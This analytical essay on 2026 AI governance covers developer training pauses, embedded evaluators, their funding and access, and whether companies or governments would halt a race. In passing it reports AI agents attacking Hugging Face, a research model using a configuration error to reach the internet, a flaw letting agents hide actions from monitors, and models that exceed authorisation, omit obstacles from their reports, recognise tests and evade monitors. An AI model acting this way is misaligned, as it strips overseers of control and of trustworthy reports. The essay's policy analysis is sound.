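Developers sometimes chose caution in 2026, even when it was expensive. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to the company's research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If staff could not rule out a real violation within 30 minutes of a serious alert, they also had to pause activity.

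OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws.

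Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions show that commercial developers sometimes accept delay. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days altogether, and a developer with a four-month lead could take both and lose only about a fifth of it. The decisions are weaker evidence that a company would keep a valuable system contained for years while its rivals caught up.

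The pauses also followed public embarrassment, when OpenAI would have lost trust and perhaps invited regulation by continuing. Wanting to avoid those consequences can protect people just as well as concern for their safety, but only when the public finds out.

OpenAI decided on its own when it was safe to resume frontier AI training. METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

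In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's own tests found the new model similar to the original Astra on most measures of alignment, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI evidently did not wait to solve the wider problem before releasing another model.

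In October, between those two decisions, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it also rated "critical" in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the company's rules call for halting further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes this rule and decides when it has complied. Less than two months after rating a model critical for the first time, the company was selling another for half the price of the model's predecessor.

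Many people inside these companies want outside help to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", along with several of the company's co-founders and staff at OpenAI. In its endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic says tools are needed to pace AI development deliberately. The signatories ask for the ability to slow down, but signing does not commit a company to do so if its rivals refuse.

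### Who pays the inspector

Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whether or not other companies did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this.

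An inspector can change the result of a race by making carelessness unprofitable. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share a market in proportion to their speed, and a developer that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose two careful developers would each get half the market, but one can work three times as fast by skipping precautions and so take three quarters. If inspectors catch it with probability p, it can expect 0.75 × (1 − p), which is less than half once p exceeds one third. If carelessness makes it only 1.5 times as fast, the threshold falls to one sixth. These figures leave out the cost of precautions, which would raise both thresholds.

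Inspection can therefore deter cheating without being perfect, but the inspector must be willing to report what it finds. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. That seems a minimum, since an inspector who fears losing a larger contract has a reason to be lenient.

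METR is in a better position because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It still needs the companies' permission for that access, and a company could refuse it after a harsh report. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the funding of evaluators as an open question. A levy on all leading developers, paid into a fund they did not control, would remove most of the conflict of interest, but none of the current arrangements includes one.

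### What the inspector may see

METR's evaluators saw a great deal at Anthropic, but they disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions and describe how the redactions affected them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because publishing a method of accelerating research would make the race between developers closer. It also suits Anthropic, which would prefer to keep the method to itself. A government inspector with access to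 the full evidence could check METR's conclusions without giving the method to rivals.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

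Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused.

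Even with full access, a small team may be unable to audit a leading AI company. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who doubts that METR's six people can do it, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could probably check whether one important system was still sealed, but they could not also review every training run and every internal use.

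MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes secure computation as a partial solution to companies' worries about secrets and evaluators' worries about companies preparing for the test. The method lets an evaluator test a model with prompts that the developer cannot see. It works for measuring a model's answers, but not for finding out whether managers have quietly given the model new permissions.

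### Who can order a halt

None of the embedded evaluators can order a company to stop. They can alert its managers or the public, but the final decision belongs to the company, which has the most to gain from continuing.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, does not change this. It asks each company for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A board committee could demand a halt, but its members would normally owe duties to the shareholders who profit from the system's use.

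OpenAI has an unusual extra layer of oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over the company's restructuring, says that OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept full control of safety and security decisions under commitments to state attorneys general. At least formally, this gives people outside the business a way to call a halt. The group argues that the nonprofit must now answer for how it handled the Hugging Face attack.

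State laws on AI mostly require disclosure. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency measures that Anthropic backed. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Amodei wrote in June that such measures were no longer enough. He wants the law to require testing by qualified outsiders and to let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, as aviation authorities do with aircraft.

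The European Union comes closest to having such an agency. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its provider, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. However, these powers mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. They may therefore not cover a system that its developer keeps sealed or uses only to build other systems. An aviation-style agency that inspected only products for sale would have the same gap.

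An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes how the arrangements could be made stronger. Public pressure alone might persuade developers to pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Developers could instead agree in advance to pause together, or let a single auditor's findings trigger a pause at all of them. In the strictest version, the law would require the tests and the pause. A shared auditor would do most to solve the problem in the race model, because a cautious developer would know that its rivals had to stop too.

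### Whether governments would be more patient

A government that held the system itself would have no shareholders to satisfy and no need to sell anything, and it could forbid domestic companies to compete. It would also have more reason than a company to consider the harm from an accident, because its citizens would bear much of it.

Rivalry with other states could easily outweigh these advantages. In the race model, governments that see each other's success as a disaster have an enmity close to 1, and two well-matched countries have almost no lead to use for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

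*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues the opposite, that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose a government values winning at 1, losing at 0.2, disaster at 0, and both countries keeping their systems sealed at 0.6. An even race with a 20% risk of disaster is worth 0.8 × (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.48, so both governments would prefer to stop. But if one could secretly continue alone and be sure of winning, the same 20% risk would leave it with 0.8, more than the 0.6 it would get if both stopped. It would cheat unless it expected to be caught or believed the risk was above 40%.

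Governments are therefore most likely to keep a system sealed if they believe the danger is very large or if they can inspect each other. The first condition may be hard to meet, because racing also limits what officials know about the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a race leaves less time for safety research on systems at each level of capability, and pulls people and AI labour away from it.

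*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that bureaucracy, civilian advisers, public input and cautious leaders could make an American national project less likely to race. Military secrecy would weaken several of these influences, since the public cannot object to a programme it does not know about.

The American government currently shows little sign of patience. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials charged with coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States the world leader in AI. The group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Trump has also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. If his administration took over a sealed system now, officials would probably face as much pressure to use it as the company had, and no regulator above them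 could order them to stop.
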